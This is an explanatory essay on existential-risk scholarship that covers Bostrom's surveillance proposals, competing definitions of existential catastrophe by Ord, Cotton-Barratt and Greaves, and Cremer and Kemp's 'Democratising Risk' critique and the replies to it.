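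| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in the belief that it is worth the risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Bostrom considers four general remedies. He rejects halting all technological development as unrealistic and as an existential catastrophe in itself. He also expects little from changing people's motives. Halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk from type 1 by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. If the number needed is equally likely to be in the ones, tens, hundreds or thousands, halving the number of attackers would change the outcome in only about 7.5 per cent of cases.

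That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Software analyses the sound and video from each tag and alerts "freedom officers", who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. Global governance would mean that some institution or dominant state could make every country cooperate. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, he argues, a country that refused to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

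Surveillance would not stop a government from launching a nuclear first strike, and Bostrom thinks stronger control at home could even make wars between states more likely. He doubts that governments could wait until a black ball comes into view, because a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory technique within days of its publication. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch the rest on.

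### How to read the argument

Cremer and Kemp describe surveillance and preventive policing as Bostrom's "preferred solution", and fear that aspiring autocrats could use his ideas to undermine democracy. They point to a box of policy implications at the head of the paper, where Bostrom writes that a general defence against type 1 would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios in place before anyone invents the dangerous technology. They also point to a version for the general public, Bostrom and van der Merwe's *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), which ends by telling readers who can influence policing or global governance that fundamental changes there "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". Another essay in Aeon, which published this version, likewise says that Bostrom points towards a "highly controlled surveillance world order".

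Defenders reply that the argument is conditional. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority crush dissent, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Bostrom and van der Merwe add that the Orwellian ring of "freedom tag" is deliberate. Bostrom told Cherwell, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single use.

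The defenders are right that "preferred solution" misdescribes the paper. But the commenter's reading is too narrow, because the policy box covers every invention of type 1. Bostrom also writes that the protection surveillance and global governance would offer is "a considerable reason in favor" of them, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that the hypothesis is false. Anyone who agrees with him should therefore view both remedies somewhat more favorably now, even if they still oppose them on balance.

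Bostrom's earlier work gives a reason to oppose such powers. In 2013 he wrote that a permanent world regime that used universal surveillance to block all change would be an existential catastrophe. Humanity could, by contrast, recover from many of the disasters he counts as devastation. Suppose, for illustration, that devastation has a 10 per cent chance of occurring this century, and that humanity would never recover from one in ten such disasters. The existential risk from devastation is then 1 per cent. By the standard of maxipok, a surveillance system that removed this risk entirely would make matters worse if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Bostrom replies that a careful system, begun in calm times, might forestall a worse one that a government would build in a panic. That is possible, but he gives no evidence that governments would stop at the careful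 version.

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that surveillance would work, citing the lack of evidence that it has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the armed forces, technology firms and powerful states that create many of the dangers often control the surveillance too. The American record is weak evidence about a system as intrusive as the panopticon, but such a system would have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which Bostrom thinks plausible, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Police who caught 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight, and one person with the worst weapons would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

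### The stomp reflex

Cremer and Kemp use the term "stomp reflex" for the way governments seize on emergencies to reassert their authority and hide how they use it. The Patriot Act, which the United States passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Congress set many of the Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Cremer and Kemp also cite the fall of the Roman Republic and of Weimar Germany, where leaders had made emergency rule routine. They argue that existential risk would be "the perfect excuse", because greater fear makes greater powers easier to justify.

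These critics also think emergency powers rest on a mistaken idea of how people behave. According to the disaster research they cite, mass panic is a myth, but panic among elites is a real danger. If so, emergency powers give more power to the people most likely to overreact.

Cremer and Kemp cite a 2018 working paper by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt as evidence that these powers lead to more deaths. They summarize it as finding that more people died in natural disasters when the executive used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. But Bjørnskov and Voigt compared the powers that constitutions grant, which a government can hold without using.

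The finding is also a correlation. A country with weak institutions might both write sweeping powers into its constitution and run poor rescue services, which would produce the same pattern even if the powers did no harm. Natural disasters are a doubtful guide to existential risk. An earthquake is over before anyone can declare an emergency, whereas measures against an engineered disease would be meant to prevent future deaths. The study gives some reason to doubt that stronger executives save lives, but it cannot show that they would fail against an extinction threat.

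### Whose security?

One response to these dangers is to change what governments protect. In *Existential security*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) argued that human-made threats to civilisation and survival are matters of security, but that the usual idea of national security could make them worse. In the nuclear arms race, for example, each superpower built more warheads for its own protection and left everyone in greater danger. Sears proposed making humankind the "referent object", the thing to be protected. States and global institutions would protect it through mutual restraint and greater resilience, and would take future generations into account. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* makes a related distinction, calling securitization "regressive" when politicians present "the Other" as an existential threat and promise to defend "our" territory.

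In *Existential security* (2023), a reply to Sears in *Global Policy*, Hobson and Corry credited him with one of the first systematic attempts to connect existential risk with security, but asked whether a policy linking the two would safeguard humanity or "globalise" power. Humanity has no government or parliament, so whoever claims to act for it may be acting for particular states.

Bostrom's own writing lends support to this worry. He remarks that his hypothesis would be satisfied if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Cremer and Kemp note that in 2002 he also defended pre-emptive action against a country developing a technology that could cause extinction, even if this violated its sovereignty.

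The preamble of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to the devastation that nuclear war would bring to "all mankind", but the treaty let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them while the other members promised not to acquire any. India refused to sign and called the arrangement discriminatory. Yet the treaty probably helped keep the number of nuclear states down to nine, which made people in many other countries safer too. A policy can serve both humanity and the great powers, so Hobson and Corry's objection applies more to the terms of such bargains than to their aim.

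Sears, who died in 2023, had proposed a paper on artificial intelligence and great-power rivalry, according to the tribute *Nathan Sears*. The national frame he distrusted has since become prominent in AI policy. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as capable as people at all mental tasks. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Neither the recommendation nor the new name suspends any normal rule, so under the 1998 theory they are at most attempts at securitization. They also do not show how far legislators or the public accept the claim, and the theory depends on that acceptance.

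### Emergency action and neglect

Others think governments have done too little about existential threats. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, describes nuclear war as an objective threat that already places humanity in an emergency, and argues that the liberal international order has prioritized preserving the nuclear order. Bostrom similarly points out that both Cold War superpowers accepted that the danger was real, but achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort.

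The same history also supports the critics. Governments treated nuclear war as a threat to survival and then adopted exceptional measures, including secrecy and presidential launch authority. Cremer and Kemp conclude that these measures made the United States less democratic and open without necessarily making it safer. A government can therefore securitize a danger and still neglect it, if it takes extra powers but leaves the danger in place.

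Some threats require very fast action. New Zealand declared a national emergency in March 2020, closed its borders and confined most people to their homes. By the end of 2021 only about 50 people there had died of Covid-19. The emergency ended after seven weeks, though the border controls lasted until 2022. Also in March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree without a time limit. It withdrew that power in June, but the government continued to rule under a series of further emergencies, citing first the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine. A citizens' assembly of the kind Cremer and Kemp favour could hardly meet in time to approve a lockdown, but it could help decide in advance which powers a government may use and who can end them.

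Much of what Bostrom and van der Merwe recommend for the near future needs no emergency powers. They suggest overseeing dangerous biological materials more closely and allowing only a few supervised companies to run DNA synthesis machines. They would also give the Biological Weapons Convention more money and the power to check whether its members comply. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

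## Existential risk as lost potential: the definition and its critics, from 2020

A government that restricts people's freedom in order to protect humanity's future needs some idea of which futures are worth protecting. Bostrom's short 2013 definition mentions only "desirable future development", but he defines all four of his classes of existential catastrophe in terms of technological maturity, so by his account humanity fails if it never reaches that stage. Later definitions don't explicitly mention technological maturity.

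### From technological maturity to expected value

The first important revision came from Bostrom's own institute in Oxford and was motivated more by logic than by neutrality. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) start with the simplest definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They like its clarity but find it too narrow. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though most of the damage came when the regime made itself permanent.

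If a regime takes over and humanity can never escape it, Bostrom's definition correctly places the catastrophe at the takeover. The definition has trouble when humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If that takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the category omits the sort of event that people want to prevent. If it is one, and humanity later escapes, then the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they count any event that destroys a large share of the future's expected value as an existential catastrophe.

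Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1 per cent. The takeover cuts the expected value of the future from 100 to 1. If the rulers later remove the last chance of escape, the expected value falls from 1 to 0, which on this definition is a second existential catastrophe. If humanity escapes instead, the expected value returns to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and suggest that the origin of life was probably one.

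"Value" in this definition means whatever people care about, so anyone who uses the definition has to supply the values. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined existential risks more plainly, for a general audience, as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That potential can be lost through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. In each case, Ord writes, humanity gets "locked into a bad set of futures". He deliberately did not specify how the futures still open to humanity add up to its potential.

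### Safety first, reflection later

Ord's strategy for humanity has three phases. People should first reach "existential security", then take time for what he calls the Long Reflection, and only then set about achieving their potential. (Sears's security policy of the same name is something else.)

Ord describes existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". The risk need not be zero, but a small constant risk is not good enough. In his example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*, a constant risk of 1 per cent a century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1 per cent to 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the risks of all future centuries would add up to 10 per cent. Humanity would then have a better than 90 per cent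 chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord therefore wants people to treat risk as a fixed budget for the whole future.

In the proposed "long reflection", people who were already safe could work out which future is best and put off irreversible decisions, such as whether to settle other stars. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes a description that allows perhaps tens of thousands of years for this. MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* supports the idea because biology and scarce resources limit what people can do today, and future people will face far weightier choices.

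### Four test cases

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the definitions to agree most of the time, but the definitions disagree on some cases that matter to the field's critics. The table shows whether each case is an existential catastrophe under each definition.

| Case | Extinction-only definition | Bostrom's definition (2013) | Ord's definition (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone suddenly dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
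| A just society lives without industry for a billion years | No | Yes, as permanent stagnation | Open: it depends on how much more humanity could have achieved |
| A global tyranny becomes permanent | No, unless it leads to early extinction | Yes, as stagnation or a flawed realisation | Yes, as an unrecoverable dystopia |
| Digital descendants replace humans | Open: it depends on whether "human" includes descendants | Open: no if they are conscious and flourish, yes if they are unconscious | Open: no if they are moral agents with a good future, yes if they cannot feel |

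Ord gives only a conditional answer about the just society. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, he writes, then permanently giving up further technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, since the child may not suffer at the time but loses a great deal later. Someone who thinks a just and stable society is already most of what humanity could hope for will reject that condition, and can accept Ord's definition without calling such a society a catastrophe.

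How to judge digital descendants depends more on facts than on values. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord asking readers to count as "humanity" any new kinds of moral agent that people create. He also lists, among possible dystopias, a world in which people replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines feel nothing. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a computer program has feelings. Greaves (2023) adds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a takeover by unfeeling machines need not be an existential catastrophe if the machines went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

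### Old values in the examples

Cremer and Kemp think that the newer wording is neutral only in the abstract. They point out that the last chapter of *The Precipice* discusses transhumanist expansion into space at length and with admiration. On the first page, Ord already looks forward to "trillions of years, to explore billions of worlds". Cremer and Kemp also object to how Ord treats collapse, by which he means a permanent return to life without agriculture. They argue that he does not explain why farming, cities, writing or states would bring humanity closer to its potential. People who care most about virtue, freedom or equality might not find a long future without industry abhorrent.

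Ord does not rely on utilitarianism alone. A summary of his chapter *Existential risk* lists several further reasons for concern, including the betrayal of past generations, the virtues and vices of a civilisation, and the possibility that humanity matters on a cosmic scale. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books found both classical utilitarian reasons and reasons based on "ideal goods" in the book, but complained that Ord did not fully explain why humanity's disappearance should matter to people now alive. The non-utilitarian reasons support keeping humanity going, but they do not show that a people who hunted or farmed with hand tools would have wasted its potential.

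A better defence is that a society without industry would be unlikely to last a billion years. Ord estimates natural risk at one in ten thousand a century, and a society that could do nothing to reduce it would survive for about a million years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would need a risk of about one in 14 million a century. Its members could perhaps keep enough science to deflect an asteroid or store food for a volcanic winter, but they would have to do this without factories. If they permanently gave up the means of protecting themselves and an eruption later killed them, then by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasoning about the totalitarian regime, the catastrophe would have already happened when they made that decision.

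The same estimates can support the opposite conclusion. If his one-in-six risk for this century, nearly all of it from human technology, continued in later ones, an industrial civilisation would last about six centuries on average, compared with a million years for the society without industry. Industry is safer only if people can cut the total risk more than 1,600-fold, so Thorstad's doubts about whether the present danger will soon pass apply here too. In this defence, stagnation is bad only because it leaves people unprotected, whereas Bostrom objected that posthuman lives would never be lived.

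### Guarding a potential that nobody has defined

Cremer and Kemp also argue that Ord's strategy is circular. Humanity would first reach existential security and then decide what its potential is. But people cannot tell which events would destroy that potential, or whether it is safe, until they know what it is.

Ord can reply that keeping options open does not require a complete theory of the good. A student who has not chosen a career can still see that leaving school at twelve would be a mistake. Cremer and Kemp accept part of this reply, agreeing that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, that an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good futures, and that most people would want to avoid extinction.

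Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody wants to keep every option open. Permanent tyranny is one possible future, and Ord wants to rule it out now, so he must judge it bad before the Long Reflection begins. Measures that make humanity safer can also destroy things people value. Slowing technology down threatens what transhumanists hope for, while many others see speeding it up as dangerous. They point out that even Covid-19, a much smaller crisis, divided people over what a good society is.

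Stocker makes a related objection, which *Long reflection* summarises. Removing nearly all existential risk will almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about settling space, governing the world and enhancing human minds, but the Long Reflection was supposed to make those decisions. If only a permanent world government could prevent engineered plagues, for example, creating one would leave the people reflecting on humanity's future unable to choose a world of independent states.

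A further difficulty for the reply about options comes from the work of Greaves, who is sympathetic to the field. She considers three things "potential" might mean. It could be the value of the best future still possible, but then the takeover in the earlier example destroys no potential, because a 1 per cent chance of escape means a future worth 100 is still possible. It could be the value to expect if humanity acts as well as it can, but that would leave out tyrannies, which are catastrophes largely because people will not act well under them. She concludes that potential should mean expected value, as in the 2015 definition.

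If Greaves is right, somebody has to judge how likely and how good each remaining future is, not just count how many there are. They can do this without settling every moral question. Someone torn between utilitarianism, a morality of rights and a religious ethic could see that an asteroid strike would be a terrible loss on all three views. But the three views might give different answers about the billion-year society, and Ord's definition would not help that person choose between them.

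### How large a loss is "drastic"?

Cremer and Kemp argue that abstract definitions can hide values, sometimes even from the researcher who uses them. Readers of Bostrom's openly transhumanist papers can see his values and reject them. But a forecaster who reports a 10 per cent risk to "humanity's potential" may have counted a halt to space settlement as a disaster without saying so.

They also complain that no definition sets a threshold. Bostrom's refers to "permanent and drastic" destruction but doesn't specify how much must be lost, how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, or how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk deserves attention. Ord deliberately left his thresholds vague, writing only that the greater part of humanity's potential must be gone, with very little remaining.

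Greaves offers the most exact definition so far, in a paper that *The Monist* published in 2024. Let *E* be the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, *E*<sub>C</sub> its expected value if some event *C* happened, and *E*<sub>X</sub> its expected value if humanity went extinct at once but painlessly. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*<sub>C</sub> > *α*(*E* − *E*<sub>X</sub>),

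where *α* is a large fraction. In words, the event must destroy a large share of what immediate extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests that *α* might be 90 per cent but that 50 would also be reasonable, and she thinks this vagueness is right because the concept itself is vague.

That is a fair defence of the term, but a weaker defence of probability estimates that use it. An event that destroyed 70 per cent of the value would be an existential catastrophe at one of her thresholds but not at the other. Two forecasters could therefore both put existential risk at one in six while estimating different things, which is a problem for anyone using their figures to set a budget.

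The definition is harder to apply to slow decline. If each of twenty setbacks destroys a tenth of the remaining value, humanity is left with about 12 per cent of what it started with, though no single setback comes near either threshold. An analyst could treat all twenty as one long event, but the definition does not specify when to do so. This matters for the "accumulative" AI risks that Kasirzadeh described in 2025, in which institutions weaken gradually before a final shock.

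Greaves is more precise about what it means for an event to bring about a loss. She imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used advanced AI to make itself permanent, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. Discovering the truth makes them far more pessimistic but does not worsen their prospects, so Greaves would prefer to count only the takeover as the catastrophe. Her *E*<sub>C</sub> is therefore the expected value if the event were to happen, with its causes unchanged, and excludes what people would infer about the past on learning of it.

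The formula also works only if extinction would be very bad. For someone like May, who suspects the world might be better off without people, *E* − *E*<sub>X</sub> could be negative. An event that changed nothing would then count as an existential catastrophe, since zero is greater than a negative number. Greaves assumes for simplicity that early extinction would be enormously bad, and accepts that people who disagree would need a different benchmark.

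### Agreement about extinction

Many people who reject total utilitarianism still think extinction would be very bad, but for different reasons. According to Cremer and Kemp, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. On this view, a plague that killed everyone would be a horror even if humanity had only a century left anyway. Other philosophers hold that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, without thinking that there should be as many people as possible.

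Cremer and Kemp infer that people with widely different moral views should care about extinction, but that few of those views have been shown to support the longtermists' concern for the distant future. The different reasons for caring about extinction also lead to different judgments in particular cases. If everyone freely decided to have no children, and the last generation lived comfortably and without distress, Finneron-Burns's reasons would give no grounds for objecting, but a total utilitarian who expected future lives to be happy would consider the outcome one of the worst things that could happen.

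Extinction is also less of a common ground than Cremer and Kemp suggest. Greaves notes that people who give strong priority to preventing suffering, or who focus on what humans do to animals, may doubt that it would be bad at all. She thinks many of these people would still regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe. For them, the extinction-only definition leaves out a clearer catastrophe than the one it covers.

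### Four separate inquiries

Cremer and Kemp do not offer a better definition of existential risk. They propose dividing the subject into four inquiries, which a nuclear war can illustrate:

- *Catastrophic risk*: how likely is such a war, and how many people would starve after it?
- *Extinction risk*: how likely is it that the war would eventually leave no survivors?
- *Extinction ethics*: would the end of humanity be bad, and why?
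- *Existential ethics*: what kinds of society are worth having, now and in the far future, and would the survivors' society be one of them?

Scientists could then estimate catastrophic and extinction risk without waiting for philosophers to agree about the ethics. Cremer and Kemp add that the two inquiries require different skills, and that mixing them has caused confusion, since journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk as the chance of human extinction. They accept that the inquiries will sometimes overlap, for instance when people have to decide whether a protective measure is worth its dangers.

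The division would improve the study of plagues and asteroids, but it is poorly suited to permanent tyranny. A regime might take over the world with few deaths and keep humanity alive for millions of years. Researchers studying catastrophic and extinction risk would then miss it, unless someone working on existential ethics had already identified it as a danger. Cremer and Kemp suggest that ethicists begin by describing dystopias that are bad under most theories of value, which would give political scientists something definite to study. Greaves recommends something similar, but she would keep existential catastrophe as a concept that depends on values and use it to prompt separate, more factual studies of particular events, such as a takeover that AI makes permanent.

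Even a purely scientific study of extinction has to define who counts as human. Cremer and Kemp choose *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can observe the species and ask its members what they want. That makes the research easier, but it also means that replacement by happy digital descendants counts as extinction. Bostrom and Ord would not call that outcome a catastrophe, and adopting the biological definition does not show that they are wrong.

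The two sides are closer on vocabulary. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised writers to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, because everyone understands it. A more recent journal review, *Extinction of the human species*, acknowledges Bostrom's wider definition but uses "existential risk" only for scenarios that relate to extinction. Comparing its conclusions with Ord's one-in-six estimate requires removing from the latter the collapses and tyrannies that people would survive, which is difficult because Ord lists his estimates by cause rather than by outcome.

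## The "Democratising Risk" paper of 2021

*Democratising Risk* sets out Cremer and Kemp's objections to the field's definitions, its focus on single hazards, its openness to emergency powers and its attitude to new technology. It also makes a broader argument about who should decide which risks humanity takes.

Cremer and Kemp both worked at the field's own research centres. When they announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2021, they wrote that they agreed with parts of longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism. The paper was in its 28th version, and about twenty people had reviewed drafts. Cremer and Kemp had approached roughly half of these reviewers because they were likely to disagree with it. Torres had worked with Kemp on a very early draft, but Cremer later explained that the collaboration ended because she and Kemp wanted to change the draft's content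 and tone.

### Three claims and an ideal type

Cremer and Kemp define the techno-utopian approach by three claims:

1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value in the utilitarian sense, particularly because posthuman lives might be more fulfilling than ours.
2. It would be an existential catastrophe if humanity failed to realise that value or lost the capacity to do so.
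3. People have an overwhelming moral duty to prevent such a catastrophe, including by exceptional measures.

The first claim combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, and the third is a demanding form of strong longtermism.

Cremer and Kemp call the approach an *ideal type*, the sociologist Max Weber's term for a simplified model of something that varies in practice, and do not say that every writer in the field accepts all three elements. They point out that people can talk about capitalism in general although it differs from country to country. The drawback is that a critic can refute the model without refuting any particular writer. Ord, for example, gives several non-utilitarian reasons for preventing extinction. Cremer and Kemp reply in a note that their criticisms apply to a publication only as far as it relies on the element in question, so readers have to check each text separately.

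To show how influential the techno-utopian approach is, "Democratising Risk" reports that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together had 1,046 citations by May 2021, while the alternative scheme that Liu and colleagues published in 2018 had 24. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers had been out for 19 and 8 years, and the other for only three. Per paper per year, the gap shrinks from more than fortyfold to about fivefold.

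### The argument from representation

Cremer and Kemp start from the claim that few people alive today hold all three views. The field's advice could nevertheless affect everyone, and its researchers were gaining influence. By 2021 the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risk in a major report, the British prime minister Boris Johnson had referred to Ord, and a London think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government. Philosophers have not settled on a moral theory, and every theory has some implications that most people find wrong. Cremer and Kemp conclude that relying on one minority view is risky, and that far more people should have a say in which risks are worth taking.

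"Democratising Risk" acknowledges that a view's popularity does not show whether it is true. Its argument is more like an investor's reason for not putting all her savings into one company, however promising.

Some of the field's philosophers already dealt with moral uncertainty by calculating an action's expected value across moral theories, weighting its value under each theory by the probability that the theory is correct. Suppose someone gives total utilitarianism a 1 per cent chance of being right and a rival theory 99 per cent. Under total utilitarianism, a plan to settle space is worth 10¹⁶ lives, while under the rival it is as bad as losing a billion. The plan's expected value is then 10¹⁴ minus roughly 10⁹, which is strongly positive even though the person is almost certain that the plan is harmful. Cremer and Kemp note that total utilitarianism tends to outweigh other theories in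 this way once the future population is large.

Bostrom had suggested an alternative in 2009, a "moral parliament" in which each theory receives delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. In the example, 99 of the 100 delegates would oppose the plan. But the seats depend on how plausible one person finds each theory, so a convinced utilitarian's parliament would still not represent the moral views of humanity as a whole.

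### How unusual are these views?

Cremer and Kemp cite a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge actions by their results. Another 25.9 per cent favoured deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, and 18.2 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. A field that relied on deontology would therefore have been almost as unrepresentative of philosophers.

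In their 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers let respondents choose more than one answer. About 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32 per cent deontology and 37 per cent virtue ethics. The new format may account for much of the rise, and consequentialism was still a minority view. Many philosophers also evidently accept some transhumanist ideas and reject others. Slightly more respondents would choose immortality than refuse it, and a majority thought human genetic engineering permissible, but respondents were about twice as likely to think that uploading a mind to a computer would kill the person as to think that the person would survive.

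The paper's evidence about transhumanists themselves comes from a 2007 survey with 760 responses from members of the World Transhumanist Association. Ninety per cent of respondents were male, and their median age was in the early thirties. The survey covers only one organisation's members, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows how many people would accept its ideas.

Surveys of public concern for future people give mixed results. In 1994 Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney reported that the median American they surveyed considered saving one life now as good as saving 45 lives in a hundred years. Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that such answers depend heavily on how the researcher asks the question. Cremer and Kemp cite *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) as finding support for adding future people in some contexts. For that paper, Lucius Caviola and three colleagues ran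 nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants thought it good to create new happy people, as total utilitarians do. But they also cared about average well-being, and some preferred adding unhappy people to a miserable world if this raised the average.

These results suggest that the public cares about future people but is not strongly longtermist. Probably few people hold all three views. If 30 per cent of people accepted each view, and the views were unrelated, fewer than 3 per cent would accept all three. People who hold one view are more likely to hold the others, which would raise that figure, but it can't exceed the share who hold the least popular view.

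### Can a diverse group beat an abler one?

Cremer and Kemp also expect a more diverse field to get more answers right, whichever moral theory is correct. They rely on the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argued in 2004 that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a less diverse group whose members are individually more capable.

Suppose there are four plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. An expert can improve plans 1 and 2 into plan 3 but can't improve plan 3. An outsider can't improve plans 1 and 2 but can turn plan 3 into plan 4.

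| Starting plan | Expert alone | Outsider alone | Expert, then outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.25 | 2.75 | 4 |

A second expert with the same training would add nothing, so two experts would still average 3.25. The outsider helps the team more than a second expert would, despite being less able alone.

Hong and Page proved a general version of this under several conditions. Everyone must rank the solutions the same way and recognise a better one when a colleague finds it. There must be no individual who can reach the best solution from every starting point. Whenever the group is stuck on a solution that isn't the best, someone in the pool of candidates must be able to improve on it. If these conditions hold and the pool is large enough, there is a group size at which a random group will almost certainly beat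 a group of the best individual performers. In their simulation, ten random searchers scored about 94.5 out of 100 on average, and the ten best scored about 92.6.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is almost trivial. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the best type, so they get stuck in the same places. A large random group contains every type, and the theorem's conditions already guarantee that all the types together will find the best solution. Thompson also attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer disputed this in 2019. That same year, however, he, Patrick Grim and other colleagues found that experts did better on less random problems, where a method that works in one place tends to work nearby.

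The condition about ranking solutions is the hardest to meet for existential risk. Someone who hopes for a posthuman civilisation and someone who wants a just society on Earth will not agree on which plan is better. Researchers also cannot try a plan to prevent extinction many times to find out whether it works. Cremer and Kemp want diversity of both expertise and moral aims. Hong and Page's result gives some support to the first, such as hiring volcanologists, historians and engineers who share an aim, but little to the second.

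The political theorist Hélène Landemore extended the idea to whole societies. She argues that since nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking a future problem will require, the best way to get enough variety is to include everybody, or a random sample of citizens where that is impractical. She concludes that inclusive democracies can be expected to make better decisions than a wise few. Her argument depends on citizens having relevant knowledge, which is more plausible for questions about acceptable restrictions during a pandemic than about the orbit of an asteroid.

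### Assemblies as a brake

Cremer and Kemp also favour democracy because it can stop experts from doing something terrible. They think a diverse group of ordinary citizens would be extremely unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a techno-utopia, even though the techno-utopian approach could imply that they should. Voters also have a selfish reason to oppose catastrophes that might kill them. Cremer and Kemp cite research finding that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and that democracy and women's suffrage make war less likely. They add that deliberating about an issue often makes people more concerned about it and more willing to act.

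"Democratising Risk" also says that surveys show little public support for using nuclear weapons. But Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2017 that a clear majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. The Iranian victims in that scenario had no vote, and democracy restrains leaders best when the voters would suffer. Restraining a decision that endangers the whole world would therefore need an electorate far larger than any country's.

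A worldwide assembly is possible on a small scale. In 2021 organisers used a lottery to choose a hundred people from around the world to discuss climate change. The group presented its conclusions at the UN summit in Glasgow, though no government had to follow them.

### The four recommendations

The paper ends with what Cremer and Kemp call modest first steps:

1. Researchers should study extinction risk separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society.
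2. They should state the moral and empirical assumptions behind their risk analyses.
3. They should learn from recent advances in risk assessment in climate science and disaster research.
4. The field should bring in people who think differently, and ordinary citizens should help judge its policy recommendations.

Cremer and Kemp consider the last of these the most important. In the body of the paper they go further, proposing that policy recommendations go through deliberative assemblies and wait for approval from a wider group of citizens. A utilitarian could accept the first three without giving up any moral belief, but the fourth would take away some of the field's independence, and it drew much of the criticism.

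### Replies on the Forum

The Forum post received more than 300 comments. One commenter argued that many worldviews lead to the same priorities. A person might reject transhumanism, want eight billion ordinary humans to live happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and give future people only 1 per cent of the weight they give present people. The commenter wrote that, for many practical purposes, this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian.

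The arithmetic partly supports this. If a life lasts 80 years, 100,000 years holds 1,250 generations of eight billion people, or ten trillion lives. If each counts for 1 per cent of a present life, together they count for as much as 100 billion present lives, and extinction is 13.5 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth 108 million present lives, which would cost $540 billion to save with bed nets at $5,000 per life. A $100 billion programme that achieved this cut would be a worse use of charity than bed nets if only present people counted, but a much better one if future people count at this rate.

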